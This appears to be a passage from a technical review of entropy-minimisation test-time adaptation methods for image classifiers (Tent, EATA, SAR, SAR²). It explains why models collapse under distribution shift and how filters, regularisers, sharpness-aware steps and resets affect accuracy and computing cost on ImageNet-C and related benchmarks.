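The experiment used ImageNet-C images with Gaussian noise at severity 3. Tent ran for 1,000 updates on each of seven reduced adaptation sets, which left out the images whose true class was among the source model's top k guesses, with k from 1 to 50. The images removed at k = 1 were also the ones the model was most confident about, with an average entropy of 1.85, compared with 2.84 for the whole set. In a separate test that removed images by entropy alone, many low-entropy images could also be left out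 with little effect on the gain.

Correct predictions may still contribute to the gain, since it shrank when Press and colleagues left out more of the best guesses, though this also made the adaptation set smaller. The source model had also learned its classes from labels, so the layout of its feature space already contained a great deal of correct information.

To see what the updates were doing instead, Press and colleagues followed the features of the test images through 50,000 updates of Tent on a ResNet-50. They restricted the analysis to 16 broad classes, since many of ImageNet's 1,000 classes are very similar, and grouped the features into 16 clusters with the k-means algorithm. Two measurements described the clusters:

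- The silhouette score is high when each point lies close to its own cluster and far from the others.
- The shift distance pairs each cluster centre with the average features of a class of clean ImageNet images, choosing the pairs that lie closest overall, and averages the distances.

They repeated this on three families of corrupted data and split each run at the point where accuracy peaked. The silhouette score rose in more than 98% of cases, both before and after the peak. Before the peak, larger rises in the score went with larger gains in accuracy (a correlation of 0.70), and the shift distance hardly changed. After the peak, the clusters moved away from where clean images lie, and accuracy fell more the further they moved (a correlation of −0.79).

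Because the last layer is frozen, the boundaries between classes stay where training put them. Pulling features into tight groups is useful as long as each group is on the right side of those boundaries. This also helps explain the removal experiment, since a misclassified image can still contribute to tightening a group, and the group as a whole may move to the right place. Once the groups drift, tightening them moves whole classes across a boundary.

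Press and colleagues compare repeated entropy minimisation to expectation–maximisation, a standard clustering algorithm that alternates between assigning points to clusters and moving the clusters to fit their points. In a simulation, the points converged to the right clusters when the starting centres were well placed. With displaced centres, the clusters looked good at first but later mixed points from different classes. The comparison is loose because entropy minimisation also moves the points, which stay fixed in ordinary clustering.

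The correlations also do not show whether drift causes the loss of accuracy. They compare datasets with one another, and the two phases are defined by accuracy itself, so drift could be a symptom of whatever lowers accuracy. They do show that a user cannot tell which phase a model is in from low entropy or tight clusters, since the updates push the model toward both throughout.

Not every model reaches the second phase. Press and colleagues call CIFAR-10 an outlier because accuracy there did not fall under Tent, even after 100 million images. On the corrupted version of CIFAR-10, adaptation changed no more than about five predictions per dataset on average. The toy classifier with logits of ±3 behaved similarly, since its bias stopped moving before any answer flipped, but nobody has shown that the cause is the same.

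### Prediction bias before the first update

If the starting position matters this much, some collapses should be predictable. In *Entropy Minimization without Model Collapse*, Nielen, Ambekar and colleagues (2026) looked for early signs of collapse in medical images, where shifts come from different scanners, stains and patient groups. They compared the share of inputs that truly belonged to a class with the share the model assigned to it before and after Tent's entropy updates. The table gives results for a breast cancer classifier trained on tissue samples from one hospital and tested on samples from two others, followed by results for two ImageNet-C corruptions.

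| Test data | Class | True share | Predicted before | Predicted after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue, hospital 4 | Normal | 49.8% | 62.8% | 52.4% |
| Tissue, hospital 5 | Normal | 49.6% | 85.0% | 100.0% |
| Gaussian noise, severity 3 | Christmas stocking | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Fog, severity 5 | Geyser | 0.2% | 25.5% | 99.3% |

In both collapses, the source model was already heavily biased towards the class that later dominated the predictions. A bias towards the geyser class is plausible, since fog probably makes an image look somewhat like steam. Where the initial bias was mild, adaptation reduced it or left it harmless.

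Nielen and colleagues attribute this bias to merging clusters. Distribution shift moves the features of one class into the region of another, so that tumour samples, for example, land on the "normal" side of a fixed boundary. Entropy updates then tighten the merged cluster as if it were one class. Niu, Chen and colleagues (2025) found related signs inside the network in *Adapt in the Wild*. During collapse, the feature dimensions became strongly correlated, and under severe shift a bias towards particular classes grew quickly in the early updates. Gradient size also spiked, which Nielen and colleagues regard as a consequence of collapse rather than its cause.

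Nielen and colleagues then tested their explanation by intervening, which gives stronger evidence than a correlation would. Their method, DSBR, keeps Tent's entropy loss but divides each input's contribution by the estimated frequency of its predicted class, so that a class with 85% of the predictions has no more influence than one with 15%. In the shared-bias example, equal weights would cancel the initial push of 0.039, though the balance would remain unstable. Tent fell to about 50% accuracy, no better than guessing, on a substantial fraction of the hospital pairs, while DSBR avoided this on every pair. On ImageNet-C at the highest severity, a ResNet-50 with group normalisation classified 31.4% of images correctly without adaptation, 32.2% with Tent and 49.7% with DSBR.

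Preventing collapse did not reliably improve calibration. With the ResNet on breast tissue, DSBR raised balanced accuracy from 87.4% to 96.5% and cut the ECE from 8.4% to 2.9%. On mammograms it raised balanced accuracy from 59.4% to 62.7%, but the ECE also rose, from 38.4% to 41.7%. The class weights keep one class from dominating the predictions, but the loss is still lower when predictions are more confident.

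Collapse is also easy to miss because the usual score averages accuracy over the stream as it arrives. A model that does well for thousands of images and then fails completely near the end can still have an acceptable average. For the medical data, Nielen and colleagues therefore held back 20% of the images and tested the final model on them.

### When drift turns into collapse

*Persistent Test-time Adaptation in Recurring Testing Scenarios* (Hoang, Vo and Do, 2023) defines collapse more strictly than most work in this field. A model has collapsed when the probability that it predicts any class in some set has gone to zero, even though those classes still occur in the data. A collapsed model can still predict several other classes, and a fall in accuracy alone doesn't count as collapse.

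The theory covers a simple classifier for numbers drawn from two bell curves, one for class 0 and one for class 1, with true centres μ₀ and μ₁. The classifier starts with the correct centres. At each step it labels new data using its current centres, then moves each centre a fraction α of the way towards the average of the data assigned to that class. Many adaptation methods update a slow-moving copy of the model in a similar way.

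Let εₜ be the share of inputs labelled 0 at step t that really belong to class 1. These intruders drag the centre of class 0 towards μ₁. If d is the remaining distance between that centre and μ₁, the drift is sure to continue as long as

εₜ > 1 − d / |μ₀ − μ₁|

The right-hand side is the fraction of the way that the centre has moved. If a steady 20% of the inputs labelled 0 are intruders, the centre moves a fifth of the way and stops. For a full collapse, the share of intruders has to keep rising as the centre moves, until it equals the share of class 1 in the data. At that point the classifier labels everything 0. A larger α or a larger share of class 0 speeds up the drift.

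This separates error accumulation that levels off from accumulation that keeps growing, but it doesn't explain why errors would increase. Hoang and colleagues set the error rate by flipping labels in their simulation, and they model updates that use predicted labels without an entropy loss. The shared-bias example partly explains the increase, because each step there makes the next group of errors more likely.

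They also found that repeating the same data can be enough to bring out the problem. RoTTA, a method built for streams that change over time, did well on its first few passes through CIFAR-10-C, but over 20 passes its error rose above that of the unadapted model. Once a model has collapsed, as they define it, they see no remedy except restoring the source weights.

### The same entropy with different accuracy

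The loss also doesn't separate good outcomes from bad ones, which makes these problems harder to manage. *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification* tested this with DeYO, a descendant of Tent that leaves out inputs it classes as harmful. The experiment adapted the model to one image at a time, using ImageNet-C images with severe zoom blur, and repeated the run with five random seeds and otherwise identical settings.

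All five runs ended with nearly the same entropy, between 0.241 and 0.249, but their accuracy ranged from 32.9% to 45.1%. The run with the lowest entropy reached 34.6%, and the most accurate run had the second-highest entropy, so entropy would not have helped someone choose between these runs without labels. The adapted weights were all about 0.9 from the source model but about 0.5 from one another, so the runs had ended in different places. Five runs of one method on one corruption are a small sample, but the 12-point spread in accuracy is larger than many of the improvements that papers in this area report.

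A mean entropy of 0.245 also implies an average confidence of at least 78%, because the largest probability in a prediction with entropy H is at least e^(−H), and the same bound holds for averages. If the reported entropy was averaged over the same images as the accuracy, even the best of the five runs was overconfident by at least 33 percentage points, and the worst by at least 45.

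## EATA: adapting only on low-entropy, non-redundant samples

Uncertain inputs drove the collapse in the two-class example with a shared bias. *Efficient Test-Time Model Adaptation without Forgetting* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2022) introduces EATA (Efficient Anti-forgetting Test-time Adaptation), which leaves such inputs out of the update. EATA keeps Tent's entropy loss and, like Tent, changes only the scales and shifts of the normalisation layers.

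Niu and colleagues also wanted to fix two practical faults of Tent. It runs a backward pass for every input, which takes time, and a model that has adapted to corrupted images does worse on clean ones, which they call forgetting.

For each batch, EATA works as follows:

1. The model predicts a class for every input, and these are the answers the user gets.
2. An entropy filter drops inputs with uncertain predictions and gives each remaining input a weight, which is larger the lower its entropy.
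3. A redundancy filter drops inputs whose predictions resemble the average of earlier ones.
4. The optimiser takes one step that lowers the weighted entropy of the remaining inputs plus a penalty, the Fisher regulariser, for moving important weights away from their starting values.

### The entropy filter

Niu and colleagues justify the filter with an experiment on ImageNet-C images with Gaussian noise at severity 3. An unadapted ResNet-50 classified 27.6% of these images correctly. They sorted the images by prediction entropy, ran Tent on only the lowest-entropy or only the highest-entropy share, and measured accuracy on the whole test set, repeating this for shares of different sizes. Adapting on low-entropy images improved accuracy more than adapting on high-entropy ones, and adding images with very high entropy reduced it. They attribute this to the unreliable gradients that uncertain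 predictions produce.

Press and colleagues later found that Tent loses little of its gain when many low-entropy images are left out. The two results are consistent if confident images are mostly redundant with each other, so that a few are enough.

EATA turns the finding into a weight for each input x with prediction entropy H(x):

S_ent(x) = exp(E0 − H(x)) if H(x) < E0, and 0 otherwise

The threshold E0 is 0.4 log C. With 1,000 classes, log C is about 6.91 and E0 is about 2.76, which gives these weights:

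| Prediction | Entropy | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Certain of one class | 0 | 15.8 |
| Fairly confident | 0.5 | 9.6 |
| Doubtful | 2.5 | 1.3 |
| Even spread over 15 classes | 2.71 | 1.06 |
| Even spread over 16 classes | 2.77 | 0 |

The threshold is lenient enough to pass a prediction spread evenly over 15 classes, whose confidence is only 6.7%. An exact tie has no gradient, but a slight imbalance creates one. If one class has 10% and 14 others share the rest equally, the entropy is 2.70, so the prediction passes and the update raises the probability of the 10% class. Yet the filter drops a prediction with 60% on one class and the remaining 40% spread evenly over the other 999, because its entropy is 3.44. Entropy measures how widely the probability is spread, not how likely the top class is to be right.

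The weight also changes which of the passing inputs affect adaptation most. For predictions that divide their probability between two of the 1,000 classes, the push on the leading logit peaks at a confidence of about 0.82 under Tent and about 0.87 with EATA's weight. Under both methods, the push fades as confidence approaches 1.

Every input that passes EATA's filters has a weight above 1, so EATA in effect uses a higher learning rate than Tent. Niu and colleagues checked whether this explained EATA's advantage by running Tent on Gaussian noise with learning rates up to ten times the default. At severity 3, Tent's error fell from 45.3% to 43.9% at the best rate, while EATA's was 42.6%. At severity 5, Tent did best at the default rate, with an error of 71.6%, and the highest rate raised this to 87.1%. EATA's error was 65.0%.

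The EATA paper tested thresholds from 0.20 to 0.55 times log C on Gaussian noise, and EATA did best between 0.4 and 0.5. Lower thresholds left too few inputs to learn from, and higher ones let in harmful gradients. *POEM* (2025) describes results with entropy filters as highly sensitive to this choice. It also notes that an input's entropy can change after an update, so an input that was filtered out before the update may pass the filter after it.

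This matters more in a long stream. The updates lower entropy in general, so a fixed threshold should admit more inputs as adaptation continues, whether or not the predictions have improved. The EATA paper's figures are consistent with this. On ImageNet-C at severity 5, the method ran 25,150 backward passes per corruption when the model was reset each time and 28,243 when it was not.

### The redundancy filter

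An entropy filter alone can speed up collapse to one class. Suppose that in the two-class example the 60% of inputs in class A start with a logit of +3, and the 40% in class B start with −1. With two classes, the threshold E0 is 0.28, so the A inputs pass with an entropy of 0.19 and the B inputs fail with 0.58. Only the A inputs then update the shared bias, which passes 1 within 20 steps at a step size of 1, and the classifier labels every B input as A. Without the filter, the B inputs push the bias the other way, and it takes more than 100 steps to pass 1.

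EATA's redundancy filter works against this, although Niu and colleagues introduced it to save computation. They reasoned that two inputs with similar predictions produce similar gradients, so a backward pass for each is wasteful. Storing all earlier predictions for comparison would take too much memory, so EATA keeps a running mean m of the predictions it has adapted on. After each batch, the new mean is 0.1 times the batch's average prediction plus 0.9 times the old mean. An input passes if

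cos(p, m) < ε

where p is its vector of class probabilities. The cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they have no class in common. The threshold ε is 0.05 for ImageNet and 0.4 for CIFAR-10.

If the running mean is spread evenly over the 1,000 classes, a prediction that is certain of one class has a similarity to it of 1/√1000, about 0.032, and passes. An even split over two classes also passes, at 0.045, but a split over three fails, at 0.055. The 15-way tie that passed the entropy filter has a similarity of 0.122 and fails too. So as long as predictions are balanced, the redundancy filter is a stricter test of certainty than the entropy filter, because only predictions with a confidence above 0.4 can pass it.

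Now suppose the running mean has 25% on "geyser", the class that took over the foggy images, with the rest spread evenly. A confident "geyser" prediction has a similarity of 0.996 to this mean and is filtered out, while a confident prediction of any other class has a similarity of 0.003 and passes. Confident "geyser" predictions therefore stop updating the weights until the class's share of the running mean has shrunk. But a prediction split evenly among 15 classes other than "geyser" now has a similarity of 0.012, so it passes both filters.

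Marsden, Döbler and Yang (2023), in *Universal Test-time Adaptation through Weight Ensembling, Diversity Weighting, and Prior Correction*, describe the same effect for their method, ROID, which gives more weight to inputs whose predictions differ from the running mean. Uncertain inputs get little weight while the model's predictions are balanced, but a lot once the predictions are biased. ROID therefore adds a separate weight for certainty, which serves a similar purpose to EATA's entropy filter. Adding a diversity rule to Tent kept it stable in every combination of data and network they tested, and they think such a rule may also be why EATA is stable.

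The threshold ε has to suit the number of classes. With 10 classes and an even running mean, every prediction has a similarity to that mean of at least 1/√10 (about 0.316), so ImageNet's threshold of 0.05 would reject every input. *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* (Guha Majumdar and Saha, 2026) used that threshold in its reimplementation of EATA for CIFAR-10-C, instead of the original 0.4. It also used the ImageNet weight of 2,000 for the Fisher regulariser, instead of 1.

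In Guha Majumdar and Saha's implementation, EATA's accuracy differed from that of test-time normalisation by only 0.09 points on average across 75 combinations of corruption and severity. Tent was about one point more accurate than both. Guha Majumdar and Saha suggest that reliability filtering restricted the adaptation, but judging by the arithmetic, the redundancy threshold was probably the main cause. Their result is weak evidence about EATA as published, but it supports Marsden and colleagues' objection that EATA needs settings specific to each dataset.

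### The Fisher regulariser

The filters choose the inputs, and the Fisher regulariser limits how far the weights can move. It adds this penalty to the loss, multiplied by a factor β:

R = Σᵢ ωᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ°)²

Here θᵢ is the current value of a scale or shift parameter, θᵢ° is its value in the source model, and ωᵢ is its importance for the original data. The idea comes from elastic weight consolidation, which helps a network keep performing an old task while it learns a new one.

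EATA calculates the importances once, before adaptation begins, and keeps them fixed for every later shift. It takes a small set of unlabelled images that resemble the training data (2,000 in the main experiments) and uses the source model's top class for each image as its pseudo-label. For every parameter, EATA computes the gradient of the cross-entropy loss on each image, squares it, and averages the squares over the images. This average estimates how strongly the model's predictions on familiar images depend on that parameter.

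The penalty pulls each parameter back toward its starting value, and the pull grows with the distance moved. Suppose the entropy loss pushes two parameters with a steady gradient of 0.01, and β is 2,000, the value for ImageNet. A parameter with an importance of 0.0001 stops after moving 0.025. One with an importance of 0.000001 could move 2.5, which is practically no restriction. The model therefore adapts mostly through parameters that matter little for clean images.

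EATA computes weight importances using the model's own predictions as labels, so clean images that the model classifies confidently hardly affect the importances. The cross-entropy gradient on the top class's logit has magnitude 1 minus the confidence, so its square is 0.0001 at a confidence of 0.99 and 0.16 at 0.6. The less certain clean images therefore mostly determine which weights EATA protects.

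The regulariser adds little computation or memory. It needs 2,000 forward and backward passes in advance and 9.8 MB of extra memory, compared with 5,675 MB for Tent with a batch of 64. Niu and colleagues found that 300 images were enough for stable results on Gaussian noise. Suitable images may be harder to get, because data from the original domain are not always available, as Marsden and colleagues point out. Niu and colleagues propose using a detector for unfamiliar inputs to pick familiar ones out of the test data, but the protection then depends on the detector.

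### Accuracy and computing cost

Niu and colleagues tested EATA on ImageNet-C at the highest severity with a ResNet-50. The table averages their results over the 15 corruptions, each with 50,000 images. They reset the models before each corruption, except in the last row.

| Method | Error | Backward passes per corruption |
|---|---|---|
| Source model | 82.0% | 0 |
| Test-time normalisation | 66.5% | 0 |
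| Tent | 57.4% | 50,000 |
| EATA | 52.2% | 25,150 |
| EATA without resets | 52.0% | 28,243 |

EATA had a lower error than Tent on every corruption. The difference was smallest for brightness, at 32.0% against 32.6%, and largest for contrast, at 55.7% against 74.9%.

In an ablation on Gaussian noise, the entropy filter with its weights reduced the error from 71.6% to 65.7% and the backward passes from 50,000 to 26,694. Adding the redundancy filter brought the error to 65.0% and the passes to 19,121. So the entropy filter accounts for most of the accuracy gain, and the redundancy filter mainly reduces computation further. Tan and colleagues found the same pattern with a vision transformer, where accuracy rose from 33.4% with Tent to 49.6% with the entropy filter and 50.4% with both.

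On Gaussian noise, EATA ran 62% fewer backward passes than Tent but took only about 10% less time (102 seconds versus 113). PyTorch computes gradients for a whole batch even if most inputs are masked out. To avoid this, EATA runs the selected inputs through the network a second time, and these extra forward passes use up much of the time saved.

Tan and colleagues got a larger speed-up with the vision transformer by lowering E0 to 0.1 log C. EATA then took 346 seconds, compared with 518 for Tent, but its accuracy was 39.5%, about 11 points lower than at the usual threshold.

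EATA's advantage over Tent is smaller on easier data. On CIFAR-10-C, averaged over all severities, EATA's error was 19.7% and Tent's was 20.2%, and EATA still ran 8,153 of the 10,000 backward passes. On ImageNet-R, a collection of paintings, sketches and other renditions of 200 ImageNet classes, EATA's error was 54.8% and Tent's was 57.7%.

EATA did much better than Tent when Niu and colleagues shuffled all 15 corruptions at severity 5 into one stream of 750,000 images. The source model classified 18.0% of the images correctly, Tent 2.3% and EATA 26.6%. Marsden and colleagues also found EATA more stable than Tent. On CIFAR-100-C without resets, for example, the error rates were 46.4% for the source model, 62.2% for Tent and 32.2% for EATA.

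The filters did not help when inputs arrived one at a time. A ResNet-50 then has to estimate its normalisation statistics from a single image, and accuracy on Gaussian noise fell to 0.1% both with Tent and with EATA's filters. Keeping the last 64 images in a sliding window raised accuracy to 29.5% with Tent and 32.4% with EATA's filters.

### Accuracy on clean images

To measure forgetting, Niu and colleagues adapted the ResNet-50 to a corruption and then tested it on the original ImageNet validation images while it continued to adapt. Tent's accuracy on clean images fell even when the model was reset before each corruption, and more severe corruption caused a larger drop. Without resets, its accuracy on both clean and corrupted images fell to 0% after the first three corruptions. EATA's accuracy on clean images stayed close to the original level with and without resets. This was due to the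 regulariser, since a version without it did about as well on corrupted images but much worse on clean ones.

Chung, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating the Bias in the Model for Continual Test-Time Adaptation*, ran a similar test, with 15 corruptions followed by clean images and no resets. The source model classified 76.1% of the clean images correctly, EATA 73.8% and Tent 49.9%. Tent did better here than in the original experiment, so how badly it fails depends on details of the set-up.

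When Chung and colleagues shuffled the order of the corruptions, Tent's average accuracy over the whole stream fell from 32.6% to 14.5%, while EATA's barely changed, from 49.8% to 49.6%.

### Confidence on the samples that pass

For an input that passes both filters, EATA's entropy loss has the same gradient as Tent's, multiplied by a weight between 1 and 15.8. It still raises the probability of the most probable class, whether or not that class is right. The redundancy filter decides which inputs are used for adaptation but does not change the direction of their gradients. The Fisher regulariser may slow the growth of the logits by holding some scale parameters near their starting values, but it protects parameters according to their importance for clean images and does not compare confidence with accuracy.

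Low entropy also doesn't guarantee that an input is safe to learn from. *Dual Strategies for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) points to tests on PACS in which some of the images used for adaptation were misclassified. The updated weights also affect predictions on the inputs that the filters drop.

Tan and colleagues, who include EATA's developers, criticise it, among other methods, for overconfidence. They measured an ECE of 8.1% for EATA on ImageNet-C with resets, barely below Tent's 8.5%. Their successor method, EATA-C, replaces the entropy loss with one based on agreement between predictions.

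Chung and colleagues compared EATA's confidence with its accuracy on ImageNet-C and found that it was poorly calibrated. A quarter of its predictions had a confidence above 0.95, though that share alone does not prove overconfidence, since about half of all its predictions were right. Adding Chung and colleagues' own losses to EATA lowered its ECE and raised its accuracy from 49.8% to 51.3%. EATA also still predicted some classes far more often than they occurred, so the redundancy filter had reduced the bias between classes but not removed it.

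## SAR: removing large gradients and seeking flat minima

EATA's filters choose which inputs update the model, but a ResNet-50 still failed completely when images arrived one at a time. In 2023, Niu and colleagues investigated the causes of such failures and found that entropy minimisation breaks down under three conditions that the usual tests leave out: streams that mix several kinds of shift, very small batches, and streams in which the mix of classes keeps changing, such as all the cats followed by all the dogs. Their method, SAR ("sharpness-aware and reliable" entropy minimisation), keeps Tent's loss and adds an entropy filter, a different way of computing the gradient, and an automatic reset.

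### Normalisation layers

When a model uses batch normalisation, as ResNets usually do, Tent computes the means and standard deviations from the test batch. Each of the three conditions distorts these statistics. A mean taken over foggy, noisy and blurred images together suits none of them. A very small batch gives an unreliable estimate. If all 64 images in a batch show dogs, the mean contains much of what dog images have in common, so subtracting it removes part of the evidence for "dog".

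On ImageNet-C at the highest severity, Tent's accuracy was only 2.1% when the images arrived class by class and 2.3% on the mixed stream of 15 corruptions. Larger batches helped on the mixed stream, but even with 1,024 images per batch Tent reached only 16.4%, still below the unadapted model's 18.0%.

Group and layer normalisation avoid this problem because they use no statistics from the rest of the batch. Niu and colleagues found that models with these layers adapt more steadily. At severity 3, Tent raised the accuracy of a vision transformer with layer normalisation from 53.8% to 70.2% on the mixed stream. But at severity 5, it lowered the same model's accuracy from 29.9% to 16.5%, and it lowered that of ConvNeXt, a convolutional network with layer normalisation, from 47.7% to 29.4% on class-ordered images. Batch normalisation is therefore only one cause of the failures.

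### The gradient spike

To find another cause, Niu and colleagues recorded the predictions and the gradient's length while Tent adapted a ResNet-50 with group normalisation to Gaussian noise. At severity 3 the gradient's length stayed stable. At severity 5 it suddenly rose and then dropped almost to zero, while the model moved towards predicting the same class for every image.

The drop follows from the entropy formula, because the gradient with respect to the logits vanishes once every prediction is nearly certain. The rise is harder to interpret. Niu and colleagues concluded that some noisy images produce large gradients, which lead the model to collapse, whereas Nielen and colleagues regard the rise as a consequence of collapse. The recording alone can't show which is right, since the rise and the collapse happen at about the same time.

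Niu and colleagues tested gradient clipping, which caps the size of gradients, on a vision transformer with class-ordered images and shot noise, a kind of grain that appears in low light. They capped either each component of the gradient or its overall length, and chose the caps on the test data, which should have favoured clipping. Tight caps (0.001 per component or an overall length of 0.1) prevented collapse but barely improved on the unadapted model, and the model still collapsed with looser caps (0.005 or 1.0).

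A suitable cap is hard to find because gradients have different scales in different models and under different shifts. Capping each component can also change the gradient's direction. Capping the length keeps the direction, but it only shortens a step towards the dominant class. In the shared-bias model, where a majority class takes over at any step size, this would only delay the collapse.

### An entropy filter in place of a gradient filter

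Leaving out images with large gradients would also need a threshold, with the same problem of scale. Entropy always lies between 0 and log C, so an entropy threshold transfers more easily between models. SAR therefore filters by entropy, using EATA's threshold of 0.4 log C, and gives every image that passes the same weight. It has no redundancy filter or Fisher regulariser, so it doesn't need images from the original domain.

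Entropy is a rough substitute for gradient size. Niu and colleagues plotted the two against each other and found that the entropy filter removed many images with large gradients, but also others with small gradients and very uncertain predictions. It kept some low-entropy images with large gradients.

The gradient formula shows how this can happen. The filter drops the earlier example with 60% on one of 1,000 classes and the rest spread evenly, whose push on the leading logit would have been 1.76. With 70% on the leading class, the entropy is 2.68 and the prediction passes, but the push is still 1.63, far above the two-class peak of 0.22. An image just inside the threshold can therefore push the logits almost as hard as one just outside it, though the gradient on the weights also depends on the features.

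### Sharpness-aware steps

For the images that pass, SAR tries to make the model less sensitive to large gradients. It uses sharpness-aware minimisation, which *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization* (2020) introduced for ordinary training with labels. A minimum of the loss is sharp if a small change in the weights raises the loss a lot, and flat if it doesn't. SAR looks for weights Θ at which the entropy E stays low even after the worst small change ε:

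min over Θ of max E(Θ + ε), for all ε with ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ

The radius ρ is 0.05. Solving the inner problem exactly would take too long, so each update approximates it:

1. Compute the gradient g of the entropy at the current weights.
2. Move the weights a distance ρ uphill, by ε = ρg / ‖g‖. To a first approximation, this is the worst point within the radius.
3. Compute the gradient again at that point.
4. Go back to the original weights and take the descent step with the second gradient.

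By the same approximation, the worst entropy within the radius is about E(Θ) + ρ‖g‖, the current entropy plus 0.05 times the length of the gradient. Suppose two settings of the weights both have an entropy of 0.5, with gradient lengths of 0.2 and 10. Their worst-case entropies are about 0.51 and 1.00, so SAR's objective is lower for the first. SAR therefore penalises large gradients without needing a cap on their length.

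SAR is not very sensitive to the radius. On the class-ordered shot-noise images, the vision transformer's accuracy stayed between 47.2% and 47.7% for radii from 0.03 to 0.1, and fell to 40.3% at 0.01. The unadapted model scored 6.7% and Tent 1.4%. This fits the finding in *The Crucial Role of Normalization in Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (Dai, Ahn and Sra, 2023) that dividing by the gradient length in step 2 stabilises the method and makes it less dependent on its settings.

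It is less clear that flatness is the reason SAR works. Like Tent, SAR updates only the scales and shifts of normalisation layers, and these are also the only parameters it perturbs. Müller, Rolnick and colleagues (2023) tested such partial perturbation in training with labels, in *Normalization Layers Are All That Sharpness-Aware Minimization Needs*. A wide ResNet reached 80.7% accuracy on CIFAR-100 with ordinary training, 83.1% when they perturbed all the weights, and 84.2% when they perturbed only the normalisation parameters. Yet partial perturbation did not fully keep the flatness that full perturbation produces, and they doubt that reduced sharpness alone explains the gains.

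A collapsed model also sits in a flat region of the entropy loss, where the sharpness penalty is close to zero. Seeking flatness can make collapse harder to reach, but the objective still favours low entropy and doesn't push a collapsed model to recover.

### Low entropy as the goal and the alarm

SAR also has a reset. It keeps a running mean of the entropy loss, weighting the old mean by 0.9 and the newest value by 0.1. When the mean falls below 0.2, SAR restores the source model's scales and shifts. The stored copy takes little memory because these parameters are a small part of the model.

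SAR therefore works towards very low entropy but also treats it as a sign that something has gone wrong. An entropy of 0.2 corresponds, for example, to a prediction with 95% on one class and 5% on another. If all of a model's predictions looked like this, the running mean would be the same whether the model was right about 95% of the time or gave every image the same class. A fixed threshold of 0.2 also means different things for different tasks, since it is about 3% of the maximum entropy with 1,000 classes but 9% with ten. On an easy ten-class task, a healthy model could fall below it.

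The alarm can also come late or not at all. In the shared-bias example, the model had lost all of class B by the time the bias passed 1, but the mean entropy did not fall to 0.20 until the bias was 3. The five DeYO runs on zoom blur were overconfident by at least 33 points, but a threshold of 0.2 would have missed them because their entropy ended at 0.241 or higher.

### What each part contributes

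Niu and colleagues added SAR's parts one by one and tested each version on class-ordered ImageNet-C images at severity 5. The table shows average accuracy over the 15 corruptions.

| Version | ViT-Base, layer norm | ResNet-50, group norm |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy loss alone | 47.6% | 24.6% |
| With the entropy filter | 53.1% | 31.7% |
| With the sharpness-aware step as well | 54.5% | 37.0% |
| With the reset as well | 58.2% | 37.0% |

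These averages mostly reflect large gains on a few corruptions, not a general improvement. For the ResNet, the sharpness-aware step raised accuracy on fog from 2.4% to 49.3%, which accounts for more than half of its gain. For the ViT-Base transformer, the reset's entire gain came from snow (19.7% to 49.1%) and frost (22.1% to 48.3%). *Adapt in the Wild*, the 2025 follow-up by Niu and colleagues, reports that the reset was triggered only three times across all their experiments with SAR. The reset also raised Tent's accuracy on the class-ordered streams from 47.3% to 52.3% with the transformer, but made little difference to EATA.

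On the mixed stream, the filter raised the transformer's accuracy from 18.5% to 55.2%, and the sharpness-aware step added another 2 points. The ResNet results are harder to interpret because the entropy loss alone reached 33.5% in this ablation, while Tent, which uses the same loss, reached only 13.4% in the main comparison.

A likely reason is that SAR, unlike Tent, also freezes the normalisation layers near the output (the last of four groups of layers in the ResNet and the last three blocks of the transformer), because changes there affect the original model most. If the first row of the ablation already included this freezing, it added 20 points on the mixed stream, while the filter added 4.6 and the sharpness-aware step added 0.1. The 2025 paper uses Tent's own figures in the first row, which makes the filter look more effective.

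### Results in the three difficult settings

The next table gives accuracy on ImageNet-C at severity 5 for the same two networks. The last row is SAR², the version that the 2025 paper introduced.

| Network and method | Mixed corruptions | One image at a time | Class by class |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, group norm: source model | 30.6% | 30.6% | 30.6% |
| Tent | 13.4% | 21.5% | 22.0% |
| EATA | 38.1% | 36.5% | 31.6% |
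| SAR | 38.3% | 34.5% | 37.2% |
| SAR² | 43.3% | 53.8% | 51.7% |
| ViT-Base, layer norm: source model | 29.9% | 29.9% | 29.9% |
| Tent | 16.5% | 47.7% | 47.3% |
| EATA | 55.7% | 46.6% | 49.9% |
| SAR | 57.1% | 56.3% | 58.0% |
| SAR² | 61.2% | 67.4% | 64.6% |

SAR beat Tent in every column, but its lead over EATA was small on the mixed stream, and EATA did better with the ResNet on single images. The size of the lead is also uncertain because the 2023 appendix gives EATA's entropy threshold as 0.1 log C, while the 2025 paper gives 0.4 log C and reports the same EATA results. Tan and colleagues' tests with a vision transformer showed that the lower threshold can reduce accuracy by about 11 points.

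SAR still failed in some cases. On class-ordered images, it reduced the ResNet's accuracy from 18.7% without adaptation to 7.1% under elastic distortion, and from 40.4% to 23.9% under snow. The transformer's results on shot noise and snow had a standard deviation of more than 7 points across runs. There are also conflicting results for SAR over long sequences of corruptions without a reset between them.

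SAR takes about as long to run as Tent. On 50,000 images with Gaussian noise, SAR took 115 seconds and Tent took 110. Only 12,710 images passed SAR's filter, and each needed two backward passes, so SAR ran about half as many backward passes as Tent. MEMO adapts to 64 altered copies of each image and then resets, so it can't accumulate errors, but it took 55,980 seconds and reached only 39.1% accuracy with the transformer.

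### SAR²: regularising the features

The filter, the sharpness-aware step and the reset all act on the loss or its gradient. Niu and colleagues also looked inside the network, tracking two properties of the features that feed the last layer.

Redundancy measures how strongly the D feature dimensions vary together. With r as the correlation between two dimensions, it is

R = Σ rᵢⱼ² / (D − 1), summed over all pairs i ≠ j

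Inequity measures how much the model favours particular classes. It takes the average feature vector over many images, passes it through the last layer, and compares the entropy of the resulting prediction p′ with the maximum:

I = log C − H(p′)

If the features don't favour any class, their average should give an even prediction and an inequity near zero. With three classes, a prediction of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 has an inequity of 0.01, and one of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05 has an inequity of 0.70.

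Both properties were higher under severe shift even before adaptation, and both rose as Tent collapsed. In at least five of the eight cases examined, the model collapsed into the class that the average feature had favoured before adaptation. On fog, this was class 974 ("geyser" in ImageNet's usual numbering), which also took over in Nielen and colleagues' experiment.

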